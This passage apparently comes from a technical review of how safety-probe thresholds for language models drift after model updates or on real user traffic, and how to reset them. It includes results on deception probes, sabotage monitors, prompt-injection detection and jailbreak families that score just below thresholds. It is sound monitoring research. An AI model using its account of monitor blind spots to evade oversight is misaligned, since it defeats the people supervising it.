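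This guarantee also fails if the negatives' scores shift. In a worst case constructed by Choi, 1.5% of the target's negatives get unusually high scores, and the false discovery rate rises to at least 82%. The reliable alternative is to take the negatives from a random labelled sample of the target. Choi compared the options in an experiment on finding water-soluble molecules, where the source's negatives were unrepresentative. At a nominal rate of 10%, the false discovery rate was 20.6% with the source's negatives, 17.7% with those plus the negatives from 100 labelled target molecules, and 3.4% with only the negatives from those 100.

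That safety limited the last method to finding only 7% of the soluble molecules. With 500 labelled target molecules, it found 14%, and its false discovery rate was 7.3%. When the source's negatives were representative, adding them to the 100 target labels raised the share of soluble molecules found from 6.9% to 15.6%, and the false discovery rate stayed below 10%.

Correcting for the class mix can also help with more than two classes. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) limits a related error, the share of selected examples whose true class is missing from the predicted set of classes. In simulations with ten classes and a changed class mix, it used 20% of the calibration examples to estimate the change. Among the methods that stayed within the error limit, the corrected versions had the highest power, often by a wide margin.

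## Resetting the threshold without new labels

Developers often already have examples known to be negative, such as the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold, and can score them again when the language model changes. Without known negatives, they can still compare the scores of unlabelled target examples with those of source examples. Methods that need less information about the target examples require stronger assumptions about them.

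### A quantile of known negatives

The threshold for a fixed false-positive rate α is the (1 − α) quantile of the negatives' scores, so known negatives from the target are enough to reset it. To keep the false-positive rate the old threshold had on the source, α can be set to that rate. The method assumes that the known negatives score like the other negatives in the target. It assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, the positives or the class mix.

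This would probably have worked for Lavi and colleagues' largest failure on Llama, where the SQuAD 2.0 threshold flagged 14.8% of answerable questions on SQuAD but most of those on MuSiQue. If the scores are roughly normal, a threshold that flags 14.8% of MuSiQue's answerable questions would catch about 69% of the unanswerable ones. The macro-average F1 would be about 77%, close to the 77.0% from recalibrating with labels from both classes. Questions that someone writes from a passage are known to be answerable, so they need no further labelling, but they may differ from the questions users ask.

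The number of negatives limits how strict the threshold can be. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule. With *n* negatives and a false-positive rate *p*, the 95% margin of error is about 2√(p/n) if *p* is small. Setting this equal to *rp*, where *r* is the largest acceptable relative error, gives

n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

Getting the false-positive rate within 25% of its target takes 6,400 negatives for a 1% target and 64,000 for a 0.1% target. Berlin also corrects a small bias. The *k*-th highest of *n* negative scores has k/n of the sample at or above it, but a new negative reaches it with an average probability of k/(n + 1), because *n* scores leave n + 1 gaps for the new one to fall into. The correction hardly matters in practice. With 50,000 negatives and a 0.1% target, a similar correction changes the rate by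 about 0.6% of its value, while the sampling error is about 28%.

A small sample can still be useful if the target rate is not too strict. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) transfers a probe for harmful prompts from a clean model to compromised versions. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, it calibrates the threshold on 100 benign prompts. A sample of that size gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points for a 5% target, but for a 1% target the threshold would depend on the highest score alone.

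### Matching the mean and spread

Instead of reading the threshold off the highest negative scores, a researcher can use all of them to estimate how the distribution has moved. If the negatives have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ on the source, and μ₁ and σ₁ on the target, the old threshold *t* becomes

new threshold = μ₁ + (t − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

The new threshold is as many standard deviations above the negatives' mean as the old one was. In the two-normal example with a threshold of 1, the formula correctly gives 2 whether every score rises by 1 or every score doubles.

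If the scores are normal, this method estimates the threshold more precisely than the quantile does. The standard error of a 1% threshold estimated from *n* negatives is about 1.9/√n standard deviations with this method and 3.7/√n with the quantile. This method therefore needs only about a quarter as many negatives for the same precision, provided that the source mean and spread are already well known.

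Matching the mean and standard deviation assumes that the distribution keeps its shape. If a few target negatives now score far above the rest, they will barely change either statistic, but they can make up most of the false alarms at a strict threshold. The quantile is safer with thousands of negatives, but matching is probably better with a few dozen.

### Negatives don't determine recall

Negatives are enough to set the false-positive rate because its definition involves no positives, but they contain no information about recall, which depends only on positives. Suppose the answerable scores in the two-normal example rise by 1 on the target. Both methods above move the threshold from 1 to 2, which keeps the false-positive rate at 15.9%. If the unanswerable scores have also risen by 1, recall stays at 84.1%, but if they haven't moved, it falls to 50%. The answerable scores are the same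 in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which has happened.

Negatives alone therefore also aren't enough to find the threshold given by Youden's index or the lowest-cost rule. When only the answerable scores have moved, the threshold that minimizes total errors on balanced data is 1.5, where both recalls are 69.1%, but finding it requires at least some positives.

A developer who still has labelled positives from before a model update can rescore them to measure recall. This evidence is weaker if new positives differ from the old ones. Berlin, whose method is for security, points out that attacks change rapidly while benign traffic is comparatively stable, and that new attacks are hard to list and label. These are good reasons to base the threshold on benign examples, but they also mean that measured recall applies only to known attacks.

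### Re-centring on unlabelled data

If no known negatives are available, the threshold can follow the scores of the whole unlabelled dataset. Re-centring moves it by as much as the mean score has moved:

new threshold = t + (mean target score − mean source score)

A related method carries over a quantile. If the old threshold flagged 50% of the source, the new one is set to flag 50% of the target. Re-centring assumes that scores have shifted by the same amount for both classes, while carrying over a quantile also allows the scores to stretch, as long as they stretch in the same way for both classes. Both methods assume that the class mix is the same in the source and the target.

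The mean score depends on the class mix because positives score higher. If both classes shift by *s*, the distance between their means is *D*, and the share of positives changes from *p* to p′, the overall mean changes by

s + (p′ − p) · D

Re-centring should move the threshold by *s*, so the second term is pure error. In the two-normal example, *D* is 2. If the share of unanswerable questions falls from 50% to 10% and nothing else changes, the mean score falls from 1 to 0.2, and re-centring lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.2:

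| Change on the target | False-positive rate, frozen (%) | New threshold | False-positive rate, re-centred (%) | Recall, re-centred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes rise by 1 | 50.0 | 2 | 15.9 | 84.1 |
| Unanswerable share falls to 10% | 15.9 | 0.2 | 42.1 | 96.4 |
| Both of these changes | 50.0 | 1.2 | 42.1 | 96.4 |
| Unanswerable share rises to 90% | 15.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 57.9 |

When the share of unanswerable questions falls to 10%, both methods move the threshold in the wrong direction. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold should rise to 2.10. Re-centring lowers it instead, which increases the number of errors per 1,000 questions from 159 to 382. Carrying over the quantile is slightly worse because it still flags half of all questions, though only a tenth are unanswerable. It lowers the threshold to 0.13 and flags 44.8% of the answerable questions.

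If the new class mix were known, the error would be easy to subtract. But the methods for estimating the mix from unlabelled questions assume that the scores haven't shifted, so they can't be used for this correction when the scores have shifted.

This problem does not show up on a balanced benchmark. Half the questions in each of Lavi and colleagues' test sets are unanswerable, so carrying over the SQuAD quantile to MuSiQue should work well. Under the same normal approximation as before, the resulting threshold would flag about 20% of answerable questions and catch about 75% of unanswerable ones. If only 10% of MuSiQue's questions were unanswerable, the same quantile would give a threshold that flags about 43% of the answerable ones.

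### Ordinary model updates

Known negatives are easiest to use when the language model is updated, because the developer can score the same prompts before and after. A frozen threshold often fails after such an update. Shire and Kim trained probes for harmful prompts on one version of a language model and applied them to a later version without changing the probes' weights, scaler or threshold.

The study covers 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. Two of the updates count twice because they were tested on both Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, which makes 18 cases. Each probe is a logistic regression on activations averaged over the tokens of the prompt, with a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts on the model before the update. The test was repeated with five versions of each probe and 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into one part for setting the threshold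 and one for testing it.

The first nine cases start from base models, which are trained only to predict text. In most of them, the update turns the model into one that follows instructions. Shire and Kim chose the other nine cases by a rule fixed before they had any test scores, and most of those cases are updates of models that already follow instructions.

In eight of the first nine cases, the false-positive rate at least doubled. It also at least doubled in two of the other nine, and fell by more than half in another. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows some of the cases. The change in the false-positive rate is the new rate divided by the old one, averaged over the repetitions.

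| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Recall before → after (%) | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base → instruct (Aegis) | × 17.4 | 39.6 → 79.1 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base → instruct | × 6.8 | 41.3 → 68.1 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42.0 → 57.0 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base → instruct | × 1.6 | 37.1 → 42.7 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
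| OLMo-2-7B, base → first stage of instruction training | × 5.9 | 71.0 → 89.8 | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, first → second stage | × 1.05 | 82.9 → 83.7 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 → v0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8 → 36.5 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the largest case, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. If the benign scores are normally distributed and keep their spread, the threshold was 2.32 standard deviations above their mean before the update and 1.03 after it, so a rise of about 1.3 standard deviations in the benign scores would explain the change. The same calculation with the recalls implies that the harmful scores rose by about 1.1 of their own standard deviations, which is why the AUROC hardly changed.

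Smaller shifts also matter at such a strict threshold. If the scores are normally distributed, a rise of 0.27 standard deviations in their mean doubles a false-positive rate of 1%.

In all ten cases where false positives at least doubled, recall on attacks also rose. The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 was more dangerous because recall halved and the problem was harder to notice, with fewer alarms and an AUROC drop of only 0.004.

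These results don't show that updating a base model harms a threshold more than updating an instruction-tuned one, because the prompt format also differed. Shire and Kim gave both models the raw prompt in the first nine cases, but in the others they gave it to the instruct models in their usual chat format. How the probe reads the prompt matters. When they used the activation at the last token instead of the average over the message, and chose the layer again, the false-positive rate didn't double in any of the second nine cases. The update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had doubled the rate before, now cut it by more than half.

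A looser target isn't clearly safer. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of benign prompts, the rate at least doubled in five cases, compared with ten at the 1% target. But the five cases that no longer doubled were all near the twofold cutoff, with ratios of 2.1 to 3.2 at 1% and 1.6 to 1.8 at 5%. Shire and Kim also tested whether the frozen threshold misses its target by more than chance differences between calibration samples would explain. On Aegis, it did for two of seven updates at 1% and six of seven at 5%.

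### Estimating the new false-positive rate

After an update, a developer can score the stored benign prompts with the new model and estimate the false-positive rate from their mean and standard deviation. With subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after, Shire and Kim compute

estimated change = [1 − Φ((t − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((t − μ₀)/σ₀)]

and raise an alarm if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the two-normal example with a 1% threshold of 2.326, a rise of 1 in the answerable scores gives 9.2%/1% = 9.2, so the check raises an alarm.

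They compared this with a check on the AUROC, built from criteria in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026). It raises an alarm if the AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or is now below 0.70. Another comparison used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for any difference between two distributions of scores. The comparison covers 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first nine cases. "Damaged" here means that the false-positive rate at least doubled or at least halved:

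| Check | Damaged cases with an alarm (%) | Undamaged cases without an alarm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.9 | 100 |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8 | 89.8 |
| Counting stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6 | 88.6 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6 | 54.3 |

The AUROC check misses almost everything because most of these updates move the scores without changing their order. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is too sensitive because it reacts to any change in the scores, including changes that don't affect how many benign prompts reach the threshold. Counting the prompts above the threshold works about as well as the formula, so most developers may as well count. The formula helps if only the mean and standard deviation are available, or if the sample is so small that it would be expected to contain only one or two false positives.

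Neither check is perfect, partly because the stored sample is small. With 1,000 benign prompts and a 1% target, a developer expects ten prompts above the threshold but could easily see six or fifteen by chance.

The formula also depends on how well the mean and standard deviation describe the change in benign scores. Shire and Kim tested this separately. They stretched and shifted the old benign scores to match the new mean and spread, the same transformation used to move a threshold by matching mean and spread, then calculated the fraction that exceeded the threshold. In the 120 combinations where the false-positive rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, this estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate 86% of the time, compared with 27% when the scores were shifted but not stretched. In the second nine cases, the rate had changed by that much in 22 combinations, and the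 corresponding shares were 77% and 41%.

This test explains the change after the fact, since the new mean and spread come from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces. It still shows that correcting for the mean alone would often have been inadequate.

The AUROC is still useful, despite the poor result for the AUROC check. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* finds that fine-tuning frequently makes frozen monitors worse at ranking, and that quantization mostly doesn't. The drop in AUROC after fine-tuning was larger there than in Shire and Kim's experiments, and neither study explains why. A developer with stored examples of both classes should check the ranking as well, because a new threshold can't repair it. Quantization may still make a new threshold necessary, even when the ranking holds. Varshney notes that some quantization methods add an offset to each channel,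 which could shift every score and leave the AUROC unchanged.

### Repairing the threshold after an update

Shire and Kim tested several repairs on the first nine cases. The simplest is to recompute the 1% threshold from the new scores of 1,000 benign prompts. The table gives the false-positive rate after each repair as a multiple of the 1% target:

| Repair | Range over the nine cases |
|---|---|
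| New quantile of stored benign prompts | 0.98–1.02 |
| New quantile of fresh benign prompts | 0.96–1.02 |
| Old quantile carried over on mixed traffic, 1% harmful before and after | 0.98–1.09 |
| New scaler from prompts with equal classes | 1.01–1.71 |
| New scaler from mixed traffic, 1% harmful | 4.7–24.4 |

The figures for resetting the quantile are very good, but they are means over many random samples, and a single reset is less accurate. With 1,000 benign prompts, the tenth-highest score determines the threshold, and the threshold's actual false-positive rate has a 95% range of roughly 0.5% to 1.7%.

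Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore recall. For the Mistral update with the largest change, recall at the new threshold was 35.1% on Aegis and 62.6% on WildGuardMix, down from 39.6% and 71.3% before the update. AUROC fell by only 0.006 and 0.004, so a few high-scoring benign prompts may be responsible for the lower recall.

Re-estimating the scaler re-centres the activations, so it fails in the way described above. The original scaler subtracts the mean activation of a training set that was half harmful. Ordinary traffic is almost all benign, so its mean lies further towards the benign side, and subtracting it raises every score. In the two-normal example with a 1% threshold, re-centring from 50% positives to 1% positives would raise the false-positive rate to about 9%. In Shire and Kim's tests, re-estimating the scaler on such traffic was worse than doing nothing in eight of nine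 cases. Using only benign prompts caused the same problem. When the class mix was right, correcting just the mean accounted for about three quarters of the improvement.

The table's good results for carrying over a quantile on real traffic depend on the share of harmful prompts being the same before and after the update. When that share rose from 1% to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and recall on Aegis fell to 21–23%. The two-normal classifier behaves similarly. At a threshold of 2.326 with 1% positives, it flags 1.36% of examples and has a recall of 37%. With 5% positives, flagging the same 1.36% requires a threshold of 2.77, which cuts recall to 22%.

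A more elaborate repair changes the activations and keeps the probe and its threshold as they are. Shire and Kim ran the same prompts through the old and new models and fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones. This preserved the ranking, but the false-positive rate often remained wrong. It was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases with a flexible map (ridge regression), and in six of the nine with a map limited to rotations and reflections. Anyone who uses such a map still has to measure the false-positive rate, and at that point resetting the threshold is easier.

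The problem also affects classifiers other than linear probes. Shire and Kim trained a small neural network on the same activations, and its false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of the nine cases. Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts brought the rate back to between half and twice the target every time.

Resetting the threshold requires running the stored prompts through the new model once, but no new labels. The developer has to keep the prompts themselves, because their old scores are not enough, and protect them from tampering.

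### Which updates move thresholds

Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study, *The Base Case*, an anonymous submission from October 2026. *The Base Case* trains probes on the base and later checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, sets their thresholds at a 5% false-positive rate, and tests each probe on the other checkpoints. There too, the rankings hold up while the thresholds drift. Updating an already post-trained model moves the threshold less than updating the base model. This supports the idea that the base model's first round of further training shifts the threshold most, which is useful because Shire and Kim couldn't separate the effect of the kind of update from that of the prompt format.

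*The Base Case* also resets thresholds by matching the old threshold's decisions on benign inputs. This works only if the inputs come from the same population as those used to validate the old threshold. In Shire and Kim's experiments, both the stored and the fresh prompts came from that population, so their results can't show how much a mismatch matters.

Activations usually remain informative after further training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that new probes trained on post-trained versions of OLMo-3 separate true from false statements with fewer errors than probes trained on the base model. When Shire and Kim retrained their probes on the updated models, AUROC rose by a median of only 0.002.

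The content of the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than the number of training steps. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions (Alpaca) and on safety examples (PKU-SafeRLHF). After 25 steps, the worst layer's false-positive rate was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times with PKU-SafeRLHF. The excess was smaller after 400 steps than after 25. Each result comes from a single training run, so the figures could vary, but the gap between the two datasets is large.

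The safety training moved the benign prompts almost perpendicular to the probe's direction (about 88 degrees), but far enough to raise many of them above the threshold. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training pushing benign prompts towards the harmful side, though they don't claim to have shown the cause.

The angle between the old and new directions is a poor guide to whether a monitor still works. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to their instruction-tuned successors and to reasoning models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, and harmful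 questions with the same words.

Tsatsos concludes that the probes can be reused, which is fair with respect to how they rank prompts. At their default threshold, however, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench. Shire and Kim note that this share rises when the probes are applied to the distilled reasoning models.

Such prompts can also reveal a larger rise in false positives than ordinary benign prompts do. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, Shire and Kim's frozen probe flagged ordinary benign prompts only 1.17 times as often as before, but flagged XSTest's safe prompts 2.2 times as often. At one layer of Mistral-7B, the probe's false-positive rate on those safe prompts rose from 5.3% to 48.0%. A developer who cares about a particular group of harmless prompts should measure the false-positive rate on that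 group separately.

### Refitting the whole false-positive curve

Some systems use several thresholds on one score. They might block an input at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, alert a person at 1% and pass the input to a further check at 10%. Resetting each threshold by hand after every update is easy to get wrong. Berlin's alternative is to keep the thresholds fixed and convert each new model's raw scores to a common scale:

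| Converted score | False-positive rate if used as a threshold (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 0.85 | 0.001 |

Berlin builds a separate conversion for each release by sorting the benign scores, estimating the false-positive rate at each one and fitting a curve that never decreases. A rule such as "block above 0.5" then gives about the same false-positive rate in every release, even if a raw score of 0.5 corresponds to a different rate in the new model. Platt scaling wouldn't do this, because it converts scores to probabilities, which depend on the share of positives.

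Berlin tested the conversion on 284,807 credit-card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. After fitting the curve to 59,706 legitimate transactions, he measured false-positive rates of 10.05%, 1.02%, 0.1005% and 0.0093% on 139,315 others, against targets of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The last rate is based on only 13 false positives, and its 95% interval runs from 0.005% to 0.016%.

This is good evidence that the curve is accurate on new data from the same source. But the test used one fraud detector and no model update, so it didn't evaluate the method for its main purpose. Shire and Kim provide some of the missing evidence, since they reset a single threshold in the same way after real updates.

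A refitted curve can't separate examples that have the same raw score. In Berlin's fitting data, 24 legitimate transactions shared the highest score, so the false-positive rate jumped from zero to 0.04%. For false-positive rates lower than any observed in the benign sample, the method extends the curve in a straight line, but Berlin recommends collecting more benign data instead of relying on this. The curve also becomes wrong if legitimate users start behaving differently, even if the model stays the same.

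## Keeping false alarms within a limit on real traffic

If developers reset a threshold on stored benign prompts, the false-positive rate holds only as long as real users write similar prompts. Developers often calibrate monitors on data that differ from real traffic, such as tidy example instructions, short prompts or single steps of an agent's work. The monitor can then raise several times as many false alarms as developers planned for, even if the language model and the probe stay the same.

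### Why monitors have a limit

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, 100 of them harmful, and screens them with the two-normal classifier. At the balanced threshold of 1, the classifier catches 84 of the harmful prompts and raises about 159,000 false alarms. At a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate, it catches only 37 but raises about 10,000 false alarms. Catching the other 47 would add about 3,200 false alarms for each harmful prompt caught.

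Nobody can review 159,000 alarms a day, and if an alarm blocks the prompt, about one in six harmless requests fails. Even at the 1% limit, only about one alarm in 270 is correct, so an alarm should trigger a response that uses few resources, such as a second check by a larger model.

Kramár and colleagues don't fix a limit on false alarms for their Gemini probes, but the way they weight errors has a similar effect. They weight the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts at 50 and the rate of missed attacks at 5, so one percentage point of false alarms counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. A single missed attack still counts for far more than a single false alarm, because attacks are rare and each one missed raises its rate by more. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, missing one counts as much as 1,000 false alarms.

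With this method, the false-positive rate can be measured only after the threshold is set. In testing, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to avoid detection.

Deception probes usually have a fixed false-alarm limit. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, set their threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies unrelated to deception. At that threshold, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies. *AgentDecept* similarly sets its limit on neutral turns. Its combined probe for falsification, concealment and equivocation has an AUROC of 0.943 but catches only 35.9% of positive runs at a 2% limit. Both limits apply to fairly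 easy negatives. An honest reply about fraud might well score higher than ordinary chat, and the limits don't cover how often such replies cause false alarms.

### Curated prompts and real users

The best evidence on how a limit carries over to real traffic comes from *Beyond AUROC*, by Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues. They trained a logistic-regression probe on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts and set its threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated dataset of instructions. They then tested it on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of prompts that real users typed into chatbots. To measure detection, they used twelve families of published jailbreaks and averaged the detection rates. All figures are percentages:

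| Model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | False positives on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, 5% threshold from ToxicChat | Attacks detected, 1% threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8 | 23.2 | 95.4 | 70.5 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4 | 17.4 | 88.0 | 68.3 | 41.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6 | 25.6 | 76.5 | 50.6 | 28.6 |
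| Vicuna-7B | 16.4 | 15.2 | 76.5 | 40.3 | 18.8 |

The threshold set on Dolly flagged 2.5 to 5 times as many real prompts as intended. Resetting it on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts lowered the false-positive rate on ToxicChat to between 2.8% and about 5%, but also lowered detection by 20 to 36 percentage points. The probe itself had not become worse, since its 95.4% detection on Llama-2 came with a false-positive rate of almost 20% on real prompts, well above the 5% limit.

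With only 200 calibration prompts, a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate could produce a rate as high as about 9% by chance, but all eight rates in the table are higher. Tehabsim and colleagues also checked the effect of sample size on another detector, MTK, which compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of benign and malicious reference prompts. With a threshold set on Dolly prompts, MTK had a false-positive rate of 11.6% to 27.2% on ToxicChat. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts gave lower rates, so the main problem was the kind of prompt rather than the sample size. They ran this control only on MTK, but the linear probe's threshold was set on the same Dolly prompts.

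Part of the reason may be that 300 of the probe's 800 benign training prompts also came from Dolly. No prompt was in both sets, but the probe had learned to treat Dolly-style prompts as harmless and scored them lower than real users' prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because a detector that needs no training prompts had the same problem. That detector measures how unpredictable a prompt's text is, and its Dolly threshold flagged 12.2% to 17.4% of ToxicChat prompts, probably because real prompts are messier than curated ones.

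Some of the WildChat alarms may be correct, since an automatic system labelled those prompts as benign. However, removing the prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak hardly changed the result. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly. If developers can't calibrate on their own traffic, prompts from other real users are therefore a better substitute than curated instructions.

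The rate can also fall below its target, which can look like a success because the monitor bothers fewer people. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, use a probe to find positions where a language model may be reciting its training data. They set the threshold so that 10% of positions in text from the Pile, a large training corpus, score above it. On other Pile text the share was 10.1%, but it was 12.7% on chat instructions, 5.7% on school mathematics problems and 3.8% on answers full of numbers. These are shares of all positions, not false-positive rates, because nobody labelled which positions were memorized.

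### Attacks that fall just below the threshold

An average detection rate over twelve attack families can hide a family that the probe misses almost entirely. At the 5% false-alarm limit on Llama-2, the linear probe detects 70.5% of attacks on average, but only one of the 500 prompts in the SAA family. Its AUROC on SAA is 0.882, so it ranks these prompts above most harmless ones, but almost all of them below the top 5%. On Llama-3, the AUROC on SAA is only 0.586, so the probe barely ranks these prompts above harmless ones and no threshold would help much.

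MTK's detection rate can depend sharply on the threshold. On Llama-2, it catches 11.4% of SAA prompts when it flags 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% when it flags 7.6%. Among 500 harmless prompts, that is a difference of only 11 false alarms. Given MTK's AUROC of 0.942 on SAA prompts, it would catch about 73% of them at the stricter threshold if the scores followed two normal distributions with equal spreads. It catches far fewer because most SAA prompts score just below that threshold. These prompts are variations on a single request, which may be why their scores are so similar. But MTK also caught only 11.2% of a larger set with 850 different requests.

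A test on 500 prompts can't reliably distinguish these two false-positive rates. If 27 of the 500 exceed the threshold, the measured rate is 5.4%, but the 95% interval runs from 3.7% to 7.7%. Another calibration sample could therefore have produced a threshold that catches the whole family. On Llama-3, by contrast, MTK fails to detect SAA even if the threshold changes slightly.

Tehabsim and colleagues also tried to close this gap by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with ones that resemble SAA. They then reset the threshold to keep false alarms within the 5% limit. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A fix for one kind of attack therefore needs testing on all the others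 at the same false-alarm limit.

The false-alarm limit can also determine which monitor is better. On Llama-3, MTK detects more attacks than the linear probe at a 5% limit (74.2% against 68.3%) but far fewer at a 1% limit (17.4% against 41.6%). MTK's average AUROC is higher, so someone choosing by AUROC would pick the worse monitor for the 1% limit.

Probes can also do better under a strict limit than their AUROC suggests. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes for detecting falsehoods with other monitors of agents that sabotage their tasks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3, and it also did better than asking the agent to monitor itself or report its own conduct. The probes and the other monitors were closer in AUROC, which was higher for the probes on two of the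 three largest models.

### How many negatives a guarantee needs

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, separates three questions about a monitor with a false-positive limit:

- Calibration support: are there enough independent negatives to show that a threshold keeps within the limit?
- Tail separation: does such a threshold catch a useful share of the positives?
- Transfer: does the false-positive rate stay within the limit where the monitor will run?

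The minimum number of negatives follows from a short calculation. Let α be the limit, and let t* be the score that exactly a share α of all negatives exceed. Any threshold below t* breaks the limit. The most cautious threshold that *n* calibration negatives can provide is their highest score, with an alarm only for scores above it. This threshold is below t* only if all *n* scores are, and the probability of that is (1 − α)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the threshold keeps within the limit, this probability must be at most 5%:

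(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

For a 5% limit this gives 58.4, so the minimum is 59 negatives. A 10% limit needs 29, a 1% limit 299 and a 0.1% limit 2,995. With fewer negatives than the minimum, even a threshold above all their scores could easily produce more false alarms than the limit allows.

With more negatives, the threshold can be lower. If it is the *r*-th highest score, it breaks the limit only when fewer than *r* of the calibration scores exceed t*. The probability of this is

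Σ C(n, k) · αᵏ · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to r − 1

and *r* can be as large as possible while the sum stays at or below 5%. For a 5% limit, 100 negatives allow one calibration score above the threshold, and 372 allow eleven. An ordinary 5% quantile would allow five and eighteen.

This safety margin lowers detection. With 59 negatives, a threshold at the highest score has an average false-positive rate of 1/60, or 1.7%. At that rate, the two-normal classifier catches 45% of positives. With 372 negatives, the average rate is 3.2% and the classifier catches 56%. It would catch 64% if its false-positive rate were exactly at the 5% limit. More calibration data can therefore improve detection without changing the probe, but not if the highest negatives score above most of the positives.

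### Support, separation and transfer in four tests

Gao applied these thresholds to probes for four tasks. The first probe detects high-stakes conversations, and the second predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request. The third predicts whether an agent in the AgentDojo test environment will follow instructions planted in tool outputs. The fourth predicts whether a web agent will fail at its task.

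| Task | Calibration negatives | AUROC | False positives, 5% limit (%) | Detected, 5% limit (%) | False positives, 10% limit (%) | Detected, 10% limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 64.6 |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8 | 71.9 | 8.7 | 77.8 |
| Planted instructions | 100 | 0.803 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 18.7 | 52.6 |
| Web-agent failures | 23 | 0.874 | – | – | – | – |

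The web-agent probe has only 23 negatives for calibration, which aren't enough even for a 10% limit, so Gao sets no threshold. Without a threshold, the probe raises no alarms, but reporting this as a false-positive rate of 0% would be misleading.

For planted instructions, the threshold chosen to meet the 10% limit did not transfer to the test cases. It was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, and with 95% confidence its false-positive rate should have been at most 8.9%, but it flagged 14 of the 75 negative test cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of at least 14 false alarms would have been 0.17%. The test cases involved different user tasks, and their harmless attempts apparently scored higher.

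Gao also tested a monitor for planted instructions that uses the average activation over the agent's whole request. Its AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the main probe, but it caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit and four at the 10% limit. The AUROC isn't entirely comparable with these counts, because it is for single attempts while each case combines up to ten. Gao had also decided in advance that fewer than 40 positive cases would be too few for a firm conclusion. With 38, the true detection rate at the 5% limit could be as high as 9%, but that would still be too low for the monitor to be much use.

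Training a probe for the relevant range of false-positive rates might help. Gao tried this on refusals, for rates up to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and the measured false-positive rate dropped from 8.7% to 6.7%. A separate version for the 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao had seen the test results before trying this, so the improvement is only suggestive.

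### What the guarantee assumes

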